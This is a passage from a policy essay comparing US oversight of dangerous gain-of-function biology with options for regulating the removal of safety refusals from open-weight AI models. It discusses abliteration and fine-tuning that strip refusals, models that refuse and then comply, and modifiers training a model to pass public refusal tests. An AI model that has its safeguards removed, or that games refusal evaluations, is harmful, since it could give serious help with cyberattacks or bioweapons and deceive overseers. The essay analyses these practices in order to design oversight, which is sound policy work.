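The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, including the design of new forms of biological agents, but it does not exempt making them. If a team uses an AI model to design a more transmissible virus, the design work may go ahead with federal money. If the team then applies for money to make the virus, its proposal falls under the policy, just as it would if a person had designed the virus.

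The one exception, for work involving a foreign "entity of concern", depends on who does the work and where, not on how dangerous the software is.

The advisory board that discussed widening reviews in 2022 also considered software that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster, according to Zimmer and Mueller. Four years later, the government chose to monitor AI in the life sciences instead of regulating it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the policy refers to the risks of AI but does not call for a ban on its use in hazardous projects.

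Safeguard removal would fall outside the policy even without this exemption. The definition of DGOF requires research "with a biological agent", and a language model is not a biological agent. Extending the policy to modifiers would require a new definition as well as removing the exemption.

### Intent and method as triggers for AI

Two ordinary kinds of modification help to test possible definitions. In the first, a clinic trains an open-weight model on its own letters and appointment notes, and the model loses some of its refusals without anyone noticing. This can happen because further training adjusts the weights to fit the new examples, and if none of them contains a refusal, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

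In the second case, someone retrains a Chinese model to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square but leaves its refusals about weapons intact. Under a good trigger, oversight of the clinic would depend on how much protection its model had lost, and the political change would not be covered.

A trigger based on the modifier's intent would work badly in both cases. If it required intent to cause harm, it would miss the clinic and most people who deliberately remove safeguards. If it required only intent to remove refusals, it would still miss the clinic but would cover the person who wanted a franker account of Chinese history and researchers who study how refusal works.

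Intent is also hard to prove. The best public evidence is often what modifiers write about their models, such as the tag "uncensored", and people would leave the tag off if a rule punished it. The biology policy does not depend on intent. It covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" an outcome, which includes accidents. A rule for AI would need the same breadth, though a clinic that never asks its modified model about weapons is less likely to notice lost safeguards than a biologist is to notice an unexpected result.

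A rule could define the modifications it covers by method and name abliteration, which is a recognisable technique. Such a rule would be clear, like the old lists of agents, but it would share their weakness, because modifiers could avoid it by switching to further training or to a weight edit with another name. A list of methods can also easily leave one out. Hacker and Holweg's table of the main ways to customise a model, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, runs from carefully worded prompts to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, but has no entry for direct weight edits such as abliteration.

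A rule that covered all further training would catch the clinic and everyone else who adapts an open model, most of whom don't significantly affect its safeguards. A rule based on the training method couldn't separate the removal of political refusals from the removal of refusals of dangerous requests, because the same technique can remove either.

### Measuring refusals and dangerous abilities

A third possibility is to test the model before and after modification and apply the rule if refusals fall by more than a set amount. This would cover an accidental change like the clinic's as well as a deliberate one, and it would work for methods that nobody has invented yet. The gap Sokhansanj found between modified and unmodified models was large enough to measure easily.

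The result depends heavily on the prompts. Some of Sokhansanj's prompts concerned rules specific to China, so a model altered only to discuss Chinese politics would score worse on them without becoming more dangerous. A regulator would have to test only requests whose answers could cause serious harm. It would also have to read each answer to the end, because Tech Against Terrorism found that some models open with a refusal and then comply. If the prompts were public, someone modifying a model could train it to refuse those prompts and little else.

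A rule based on a measured drop in refusals would also miss any model that refused nothing to begin with, such as GLM-5.2 on SaferAI's tasks. The rule should therefore consider how often the modified model complies, as well as how much less it refuses than the original. Even then, it would miss someone who trained a model on dangerous biology without changing its refusals.

Oversight could also be triggered by the base model's dangerous abilities, an approach closer to the old lists of biological agents. An evaluator would test each important open-weight model at release and record which ones could give serious help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Modifiers could then look up the model they planned to use. Most of the thousands of altered models now in circulation would not be covered, because they descend from small models with little dangerous ability, so overseers could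 focus on the few built from more dangerous ones.

Used alone, this trigger would cover every adaptation of a powerful model, including the clinic's, even if the clinic's version kept all of the original's refusals. It would also miss abilities that a modifier adds later. Evaluators can also disagree about the same model, as Anthropic and CAISI did over GLM-5.3.

The threshold would need to be a fixed level of danger. EU law uses a moving threshold for its most heavily regulated class of models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model can qualify by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, expects that level to rise as the field advances. A moving threshold suits a law about the leading companies, but it would be perverse for safeguard removal, because a model that can help someone make a weapon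 remains dangerous after a better model appears.

### Computing power and the EU's one-third criterion

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, most duties for a general-purpose model fall on its "provider", normally the company that develops the model and places it on the European market. Providers must document the model, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act leaves open when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest using computing power to decide.

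Under the full text, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, modifiers become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

The guidelines give an approximate formula for the training of many large language models:

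FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs, and tokens are the words and word fragments the model trains on. The factor of six is a rule of thumb. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier who then trains it on 10 million tokens uses 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth as much. Since the number of parameters is the same, the modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed one third of the original compute.

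| Training on a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Short further training | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00007% |
| EU fallback threshold | About 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.5% |
| EU one-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

The fallback threshold applies when a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model. The threshold is one third of 10²³ FLOP for most general-purpose models and one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. Even the lower figure is nearly 8,000 times what the short training run used.

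Abliteration involves no retraining, so its computing power is estimated instead by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Vonk put the processor time that Anthropic needed to abliterate GLM-5.3 at about 2,200 hours. If the chips were Nvidia H100s running at half their top speed, as in one of the Commission's examples, the work took roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about an eighth of the lower fallback threshold, even though GLM-5.3 is one of the most capable open-weight models. The true figure is probably lower, since the Commission does not count computing power spent on evaluating a model.

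A computing power threshold misses almost all safeguard removal. It would also miss the clinic and, rightly, the political retraining. It would catch a large and possibly harmless project, such as a government training an open model on trillions of tokens in its national languages. The Commission chose the threshold to find modifications big enough to change a model significantly. That is a reasonable guess for modifications that add knowledge or ability, but it fails for refusals because removing them takes so little computing power.

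In theory, the Commission could still act below the threshold, because the criterion is only indicative and removing the refusals from a very capable model arguably changes its systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. But it also says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. A modifier who relied on that statement could fairly complain if the Commission took a different view.

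The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving responsibility for smaller modifications with the original provider. It notes an exception for modified models put on the market under the modifier's own name or trademark, which might matter to a company that removes a model's safeguards and sells the result under its own brand. The guidelines' section on modifiers gives no rule for adding up a series of small changes by different people.

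The Commission describes the one-third criterion as forward-looking, admits that few modifications may currently meet it, and says it may change its approach. It does not appear to have done so in 2026. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, has since issued another FAQ that covers modified models, but CADE's summary of it, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, mentions no new threshold. The criterion matters more now that the Office has enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office gained them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to providers three weeks later.

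### Combining two triggers

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compares two ways to decide whether a modified model counts as new. A regulator could test the original and modified models and measure how far their abilities or individual answers differ. Or it could use proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of computing power or data used in the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold, which they regard as a matter of law and policy, and they doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. If they are right, no threshold based on the size of a modification can guarantee that safeguards survive changes below it.

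Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test that combines a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. The risk assessment is the useful part for safeguard removal. They also point out that anyone who keeps a copy of the original can run the same tests on both versions to see whether a harmful answer comes from the original or the modified one. This is easy with open-weight models, since the original usually remains available to download.

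For safeguard removal, it would be better to pair the risk assessment with a measure of the base model's abilities than with computing power. A modification would be covered if an evaluator had found that the base model could give serious help with a short list of grave harms, and if the modified version readily complied with requests for that help. The biology policy similarly considers both what an experiment changes and how bad the consequences could be, but here both conditions would be tested against published thresholds.

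Under this rule, the clinic would be covered only if it had chosen a dangerous model and the modified version had lost the refusals that mattered, which it could check by running a set of prompts before sharing the model. The model that discusses Tiananmen Square would not be covered as long as it still refused requests about weapons. An abliterated version of a small, weak model would not be covered either, but a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed would be if evaluators judged its hacking ability serious enough. To account for abilities added later, anyone who trained a model on dangerous material would also need to have the modified version's abilities tested.

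The threshold would be easier to set for hacking, where evaluators can count working exploits. For biology, deciding which models are dangerous enough would have to rest largely on specialists' judgement.

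## Expert review before the work begins

When a published threshold is not enough to determine whether an experiment is too dangerous, governments can ask specialists to decide before it starts. US health officials began doing this for a small class of pathogen research in 2017, and the July 2026 policy gives the task to a single national body. Reviewers have power in both systems because they assess the scientist's plan before the scientist receives the money.

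### From a pause to a panel

The first panel grew out of the funding pause of October 2014. The pause covered 18 projects and contracts, seven of which officials later exempted, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing (2025). Meanwhile, the White House studied how to weigh the risks and benefits of such work, and in January 2017 it published guidance for agencies that wanted to fund it again. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, responded that December with a framework called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". The Congressional Research Service notes in its longer report that no other agency set up a review process under the guidance.

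P3CO applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a potential pandemic pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or more harmful. Pathogens found in nature were exempt, however dangerous, as the *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* explains. The framework comes from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that deals with health emergencies.

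A scientist applied for a grant as usual, and other scientists judged the proposal's merit. If the funding agency thought P3CO applied, it sent the proposal to an HHS review group, along with a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks. The group considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the researchers could do the work safely, and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. The funding agency then decided whether to fund the work, and it could write the group's recommended changes into the terms of the award.

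ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists every project the group considered. There were four.

| Referred | Project | Group's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 influenza | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of avian influenza in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Only the other work funded |
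| 2024 | Not disclosed | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Nothing funded |

Both approved projects had passed peer review in 2013. Their money then went to other work because of the pause, and NIH's infectious-disease institute did not release funds for the disputed experiments until 2019. The pause caused most of that delay, since the institute referred the projects to HHS only in 2018.

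The group turned down two of the four cases it reviewed, so its review was more than a formality. But four cases are too few to show whether it judged well, and nobody can observe the accidents its refusals may have prevented.

A refusal meant that the federal government would not pay for the work, but the experiment remained legal and the applicant could still do the rest of the project, as happened in 2019. HHS does not publish proposals that it declined to fund, which makes its refusals hard to learn from. The Congressional Research Service (2022) had earlier described the 2019 project as approved with extra safeguards, and said the researchers then switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. ASPR now says the work was unacceptable in the form proposed. Outsiders cannot tell which description is fairer, or how many other projects an agency referred and then withdrew.

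### Projects that never reached the panel

Most of the published criticism concerned how officials chose cases and how little they disclosed. In February 2022 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to evaluate P3CO and the separate dual-use policies (NSABB, 2023). The campaign group U.S. Right to Know summarized the board's view in the title *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. One disputed phrase was "reasonably anticipated". This wording mattered a great deal because the scientist and the funding agency applied it first, and the panel never saw projects that they thought fell outside it.

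The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, assessed the framework in 2023. It recommended that HHS adopt standard terms for identifying the proposals that needed review, and tell the public what expertise the reviewers had and how they applied their criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. By December 2025 it had not carried out the recommendations, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

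The best-known dispute over which studies should be reviewed concerns coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In an NIH-funded study, researchers put spike proteins (which viruses use to attach to cells) from eight coronaviruses into one bat coronavirus, and the altered virus could infect human cells. Critics argue that the pause should have covered this work and that the P3CO panel should later have reviewed it. Others reply that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the change did not make it more transmissible. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor P3CO applied.

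U.S. Right to Know later obtained emails about how NIH screened proposed experiments at the institute. Its article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that in mid-2016 an ad hoc committee of NIH scientists debated whether the work needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions instead of checking further. The group campaigns on this issue, and its reading is hostile. Even so, the dispute concerns a decision that a few officials made informally, at a stage with no outside expert review.

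Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that US oversight was imperfect but "arguably" the most rigorous in the world. That may well be right, but the panel still heard fewer than one case a year.

### One national body

The 2026 policy tries to repair the selection stage by making every applicant answer the question in writing. The U.S. Government sets out the process roughly as follows:

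1. The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, decides whether it involves dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) or potential DGOF research and signs a statement, called an attestation, giving the answer.
2. If the project might qualify, the investigator writes an initial risk-benefit analysis with the university's institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
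3. A designated official at the university certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.
4. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for cases that applicants missed. If it is considering paying for potential DGOF research, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan.
5. The independent third-party review body (ITPRB) examines these documents and sends the agency a recommendation.
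6. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the investigator must follow the plan, and the IRE checks on the work at least once a year.

An investigator whose funded work unexpectedly starts to look like DGOF research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The ITPRB should finish its review within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable". The 90 days start when it receives the documents, so they don't include the time scientists and universities spend preparing them. After consulting two senior White House officials, heads of agencies can request a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days. They can do so only if the research's potential benefits exceed its risks and the research either responds directly to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

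The ITPRB's members must cover many fields, including molecular biology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. Machine learning is not on the list, though the board may add other areas. The policy requires the board to name its members and to report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. These requirements address part of GAO's complaint about secrecy. The policy gives applicants no way to appeal if the board advises against funding them.

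The *Risky Research Review Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2024, would have gone further by creating an independent agency with a board of nine presidential appointees. Two similar bills followed in March 2025. According to GAO, the board they propose would review and approve federal funding, whereas the ITPRB only advises.

The ITPRB may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year to discourage false answers. At the full 25% rate, an investigator who falsely attested on four proposals would have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of facing at least one audit. An audit might still miss a false answer, and the policy does not require any audits. Even a modest chance of discovery matters, though, because a university could lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for further life-science funding for up to five years.

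Federal agencies had to establish the ITPRB by 18 October 2026. In early December, ASPR was still promising further details "at a later date", and its page named no members and listed no reviews under the new policy. According to the page, a federally funded research and development centre, which works for the government but is not part of it, would administer the ITPRB to protect its independence.

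Guidance for universities is also late, or at least hard to find. NIH announced in July that it would issue its own within 120 days, by 17 November, but it does not appear to have done so. The policy is inconsistent about the deadline, since another passage gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027.

The 40 projects that 虎嗅网 counts as suspended must wait for both the body and the guidance. Nobody can yet conduct the reviews, and some of the scientists have waited nearly a year and a half for one.

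### Ninety days against six

Abliteration launched its stripped version of GLM-5.3 six days after the original model was released. A 90-day review that began on the day of the original release would have ended on 23 November, twelve weeks after the stripped version went on sale.

A faster committee would not solve this, because someone who wants to modify an open-weight model doesn't need its approval to start. A virologist waits for the committee because the grant comes only after its decision, but the modifier has already downloaded everything the work requires.

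Expert review also seems too slow for the number of cases. P3CO reviewers considered four projects in about seven years. A board that decided one case every working day would need about 33 years to review the 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's count, even if it reviewed nothing new.

Volume is easier to manage, though. Requiring review only for models with dangerous abilities would exclude most of those repositories, and the remaining caseload might be small enough for the board to deliberate on each case. The board could also decide once for a whole family of models which kinds of modification need review, instead of starting again with each upload, but neither change would get anonymous modifiers to apply.

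Central review in the P3CO style therefore fails for most safeguard removal. A good trigger can define which work needs review, but reviewers have no leverage over a hobbyist or a criminal and no time to act. A company that sells a model with its safeguards removed can at least be identified, but it also has no reason to wait unless a law or a supplier requires approval.

### What a committee could judge well

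Some people who work on safeguard removal are identifiable, plan their work in advance and have a reason to wait for review. A university group may need a grant or time on a large computer. A security researcher may want access to a model whose safeguards another laboratory has removed and which that laboratory has kept private. For these people, a review committee could work much as it does in biology, and in some respects better.

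A doctoral student might want to find out how a model's weights produce refusals. The committee could ask, as the P3CO panel did about viruses, whether a safer method would answer the question equally well. A small model with little dangerous knowledge would often do, because the student is studying how the model refuses, not what its answers contain. The committee could approve a study on such a model quickly, perhaps under a standing rule that covers all similar work on weak models.

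A different applicant might want to remove the safeguards from one of the most capable open models to measure how much it helps novices with laboratory biology. Testing a weak model would not answer that question. The committee would need to consider whether the result would be useful enough, who would hold the altered weights, whether the machines would be cut off from the internet, and what the team would do if the model proved more dangerous than expected. The 24-hour rule in the 2026 policy would be easy to apply, since researchers can halt a computer experiment at any moment.

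Reviewers of such a project could also have better evidence than biologists do. The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers doubt whether anyone can reliably weigh the risks of gain-of-function work against its benefits, because data are missing and people differ in how much risk they accept. Others reply that many fields assess risk with incomplete data. GAO also found no broad agreement on how much the research had directly contributed to vaccines or treatments.

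The committee would not have to predict everything a model might do before allowing researchers to remove its safeguards. A model without safeguards cannot escape from an isolated machine as a virus can, so the committee could allow the removal, look at what the model does, and then decide who else may have the weights. An auditor could check the researchers' account by running test prompts on the model, which is more direct than reading a grant proposal.

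Committee review works best for requests for access, because the holder of the model can refuse them. Reviewers could check who the applicant is, whether the unmodified model would be enough, and how the applicant would prevent theft. The committee would lose its value once somebody posted an equivalent model publicly, because an applicant it refused could download that model from Hugging Face in a few minutes.

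Existing arrangements cover parts of this work. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review asks researchers seeking money from the university's AI institute to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes, and the institute withholds the money until the process is complete. Brenneis proposes ethics committees that would do something similar more widely. Vonk mentions developers' access programmes for vetted defenders, which show that a company can screen people before letting them use a powerful model.

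None of these is a central board for research on removing safeguards. The US government has not created one either, and the July 2026 policy gives its interagency group on AI and biology no power to approve or refuse a project. A central board would have an advantage over separate university panels because few universities have people who understand model weights, cyberattacks and pathogens well enough to judge all three. It could copy the independence of the proposed US Senate board and the ITPRB, but its members would need quite different expertise.

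### The burden on careful people

One objection to any board of this kind is that it would burden only conscientious groups. A university laboratory would spend three months filling in forms, perhaps to study how dangerous a model becomes once its safeguards are removed, while an anonymous user uploaded such a version of the same model within the week.

Biologists make a similar complaint about the 2026 policy. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' warnings that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training for safe work instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. Delay could do more harm in AI, because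 attackers would be using the model while defenders waited for permission to study it.

The strongest argument for review, even though the people a committee worries about most will never apply, is that careless and malicious people depend on the work of careful ones. Abliteration came out of research, and criminals can download what more skilled people have made. If a committee persuades a laboratory to test a new removal technique on a weak model, or to keep the altered weights of a strong one private, it reduces what everyone else can copy. Well-meaning researchers can also use poor judgement. The influenza researchers whose projects HHS sent back were not trying to hurt anyone, but reviewers still thought the work could be safer.

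This answer is convincing for a new technique, or for the first version without safeguards of a model far more capable than any before it, but it is weak for routine removal. Weidmann's program already automates abliteration, so making a university wait for a committee's approval to run it would protect nobody.

A board could limit the burden by reviewing only cases where a laboratory would add something that others could not easily get. It could also promise an answer within a week or two and give researchers something in return, such as computing time or access to a model they could not otherwise study. Without such a benefit to grant or withhold, the board would have to rely on researchers volunteering for review.

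## Conditions attached to research money

A review board's advice matters in biology because a funding agency can act on it. The agency can also write rules into the grant and cut off the money if the scientist breaks them. Most American oversight of risky biology works this way, so it depends on scientists and their employers needing federal money.

### Why the rules come with the grant

The United States has no general laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). One federal programme regulates work with listed agents and toxins regardless of who funds it, but federal policy otherwise does not cover most privately funded research.

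Funding agencies filled much of this gap. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) notes that NIH developed protections for human research subjects at its own hospital before legislatures acted. In the early days of genetic engineering, leading scientists worked with an NIH panel to write biosafety guidelines. An agency that already awards grants can add a condition to them much faster than Congress can pass a law.

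The weakness of funding conditions is that they bind only those who take the money. NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering apply only to institutions that accept its grants. Bloomfield and colleagues say such limits have left much of the private sector with only voluntary commitments.

### How a condition becomes enforceable

The agency first puts the rule in the terms of the award, so that anyone who accepts the money also accepts the rule. It then asks a named person to certify compliance. In August 2026, NIH proposed that a senior official at each institution sign a written biosafety assurance, which would need the agency's approval and last four years.

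Signing a false statement to get research money can be expensive. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly obtains federal money through a false claim can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can bring the case and keep part of the proceeds. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a scientist who makes an honest mistake is not liable, but one who ignores obvious warning signs may be.

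The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research directs agencies to have recipients confirm that compliance is material. This strengthens the government's position, though the Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a label does not by itself establish materiality. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) adds that how far the clause reaches, including whether it covers progress reports and invoices, will depend on how agencies word each award.

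An agency can revoke funding or impose the ban of up to five years without going to court. It may also treat a scientist's violation as the university's, which gives the university a strong reason to check its staff. Agencies have until 16 January 2027 to put these terms into their awards.

The policy also covers research that the government does not fund. An institution that receives any federal life-science money must assess all its life-science research and report each year any DGOF or potential DGOF work that has other funding. A university could therefore breach its federal terms by failing to report an experiment paid for by a drug company. But it only has to report the private work. The U.S. Government "strongly" encourages, but does not require, such institutions to develop procedures for stopping DGOF research.

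### EcoHealth Alliance

The fullest recent example of enforcement concerns EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that studied diseases in wildlife. In May 2014, NIH's infectious-disease institute awarded it a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses in partnership with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) explains that EcoHealth was responsible for the whole project, including the work in Wuhan.

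In 2016 NIH asked whether the project fell under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that its hybrid viruses were highly unlikely to cause disease, and offered to stop if any grew much better than expected. NIH agreed that the pause did not apply but turned the offer into a special condition. If a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop experimenting with it and report the result. NIH accidentally left the condition out of the 2017 renewal. In 2018 it added back a weaker version that required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately but did not automatically halt the work.

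EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due in September 2019 but arrived in August 2021. It described an experiment that might have exceeded the tenfold limit, and EcoHealth had sent no notice of it. EcoHealth said it had already reported this experiment the year before. NIH's experts thought the two reports probably described different experiments, and in November 2021 NIH asked for the laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth did not have them, so it forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute and received no reply. Its agreement with the institute also lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the records.

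EcoHealth blamed the late report on being locked out of NIH's online system. NIH's logs showed no lockout and recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021.

HHS debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years in September 2023, and the institute did not contest the case. HHS suspended EcoHealth on 15 May 2024 and debarred it in January 2025. HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) excludes the organisation from grants and contracts across the executive branch until 14 May 2029, five years from the suspension. Debarments normally last no more than three years. Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025) reported that HHS also debarred Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's former president, for five years. According to doc.surf's *EcoHealth Alliance*, EcoHealth had closed by April 2025 and Daszak was leading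 a new non-profit.

Daszak told the World Socialist Web Site (2025) that Congress needed a scapegoat for the pandemic. NIH's first attempt to end the grant gives this complaint some support. In April 2020 the agency told EcoHealth it was reviewing allegations that Covid-19 had come from the Wuhan laboratory. Five days later it terminated the grant "for convenience", a ground that requires no finding of misconduct. It reinstated the grant in July but suspended the work. The debarment is better supported because it rests on the late report, the missing records and misleading statements. Democrats on the House subcommittee that investigated EcoHealth concluded it had not caused the pandemic, but they too criticised its conduct.

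In January 2023 HHS's inspector general found that NIH, the funder, had failed to monitor the work effectively, as had EcoHealth. Associated Press' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026) reports that David Morens, a former senior adviser at the NIH institute that funded the grant, admitted conspiring to defraud the government. According to Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty*, Morens had pledged to help get the terminated grant restored. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders, to enforce rules on biological data. NIH's hasty termination of the grant and Morens's conduct both support that proposal.

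The condition was well designed in one respect, because a laboratory can measure tenfold growth. It was weak on detection, because NIH relied on EcoHealth to report a breach and EcoHealth relied on a laboratory in another country. HHS acted more than four and a half years after the report was due.

HHS did not have to prove that the experiment was dangerous, because failing to produce the records was itself a breach. A funder of AI research could likewise require a team that removes a model's safeguards to keep the altered weights and a log of who used them, and to produce both on request. The funder could also collect copies of the log during the work, so that it would not have to request them from a distant partner years later.

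### Horsepox without a federal grant

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans described in the journal *PLOS ONE* how they had built the horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox, which scientists believe no longer exists in nature, is a close relative of smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox the same way. Noyce and Evans worked at the University of Alberta in Canada. Lederman ran Tonix, an American drug company that funded the project in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine. The work cost about $100,000.

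US agencies did not fund the horsepox project, so they had no grant to attach a condition to. Even if they had funded it, the federal policy of the time would probably not have applied, because horsepox was not among its fifteen named agents. The 2026 definition includes the reconstruction of an extinct agent if the consequences could be serious enough. But a company that takes no federal life-science money could still repeat the project in its own laboratory. The policy only encourages such a company to adopt equivalent oversight, though failing to do so may affect its chances of receiving federal money later.

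The U.S. Government acknowledges this gap in the policy's first footnote, where it writes that "additional statutory action is required" to stop American entities from conducting or funding any DGOF research. An interagency group is to explore new rules or legislation that would cover private money.

### Who pays for safeguard removal

Anthropic needed $4,400 to abliterate GLM-5.3, less than a twentieth of what it cost to synthesise horsepox. Many smaller models cost under $200 to abliterate. A researcher who dislikes a funder's conditions could easily pay these sums personally, so funders would have almost no leverage if they could withhold only the cost of the removal.

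Funders can threaten more than the money spent on the experiment itself. Suppose a professor spends $200 removing a model's safeguards, and the laboratory also depends on a $500,000 public grant. If the grant's terms covered all the laboratory's work on safeguard removal, as the 2026 policy covers privately funded biology, the professor would risk $500,000 to avoid a rule about a $200 experiment. A funder's influence therefore depends on how much a modifier stands to lose, which varies a great deal.

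| Modifier | Likely source of money | What a research funder could do |
|---|---|---|
| University researcher | Public grants, foundations, donated computing time | Set terms for the whole laboratory |
| Independent safety researcher | Philanthropic grants, cloud credits | Set terms for the project and for later grants |
| Large AI company | Sales and investors | Very little |
| Company selling stripped models | Customers and investors | Very little |
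| Hobbyist | Own pocket | Nothing |
| Criminal | Own pocket or proceeds of crime | Nothing |

The first two rows include researchers who helped write the paper on pathogen data and had also tested the protections of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers had deliberately left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The testers restored an ability this had removed by training the model further on viruses that infect humans. The retrained model was better than the original at predicting other such viruses and at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity.

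All six people who did the Evo 2 experiment named funders in the later paper they published with Bloomfield and colleagues. Three had support from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and another had NIH grants. These disclosures do not show who paid for the experiment, but they do show that each of the six had a reason to stay on good terms with a funder. The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, so NIH could not rely on it to control such an experiment, but NIH could write a separate condition into its grants.

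Public research agencies have the widest reach, because universities depend on their funding every year. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the National Science Foundation, which funds much of academic computer science. It could copy the institution-wide reporting duty and ask universities to declare any project that removes the safeguards from a highly capable model, whoever pays for it. A university's report would be easier to check than one from a partner laboratory abroad.

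Public computing programmes can set stricter conditions, though they cover less work. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot and Britain's AI Research Resource give researchers time on large machines that few university departments could afford. An operator can ask what a project will do before it starts, and can end the allocation if the team breaks its terms. This could work for the more dangerous models that need data-centre hardware, but it gives no control over small models that run at home.

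Cloud companies that give researchers free credits can set similar terms, but they have less leverage because a team that loses the credits can pay another company for the same machines. Philanthropic funders may be the only source of income for some independent safety researchers. These funders pay for such work to reduce the risks of AI, so they have good reason to ask how a grantee will store altered weights and whether a less capable model would be enough.

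Conditions that cover a whole institution also give the funder much power, which it may use for other purposes. As Bloomfield writes in *Republic of Science Grants*, the Trump administration has used science funding to govern what researchers and universities say and study, whom they hire and how they invest. An official with similar aims could use a vague rule about "unsafe" modifications to punish a laboratory for retraining a model to discuss a forbidden political subject. Limiting the condition to a short list of grave harms would help prevent this.

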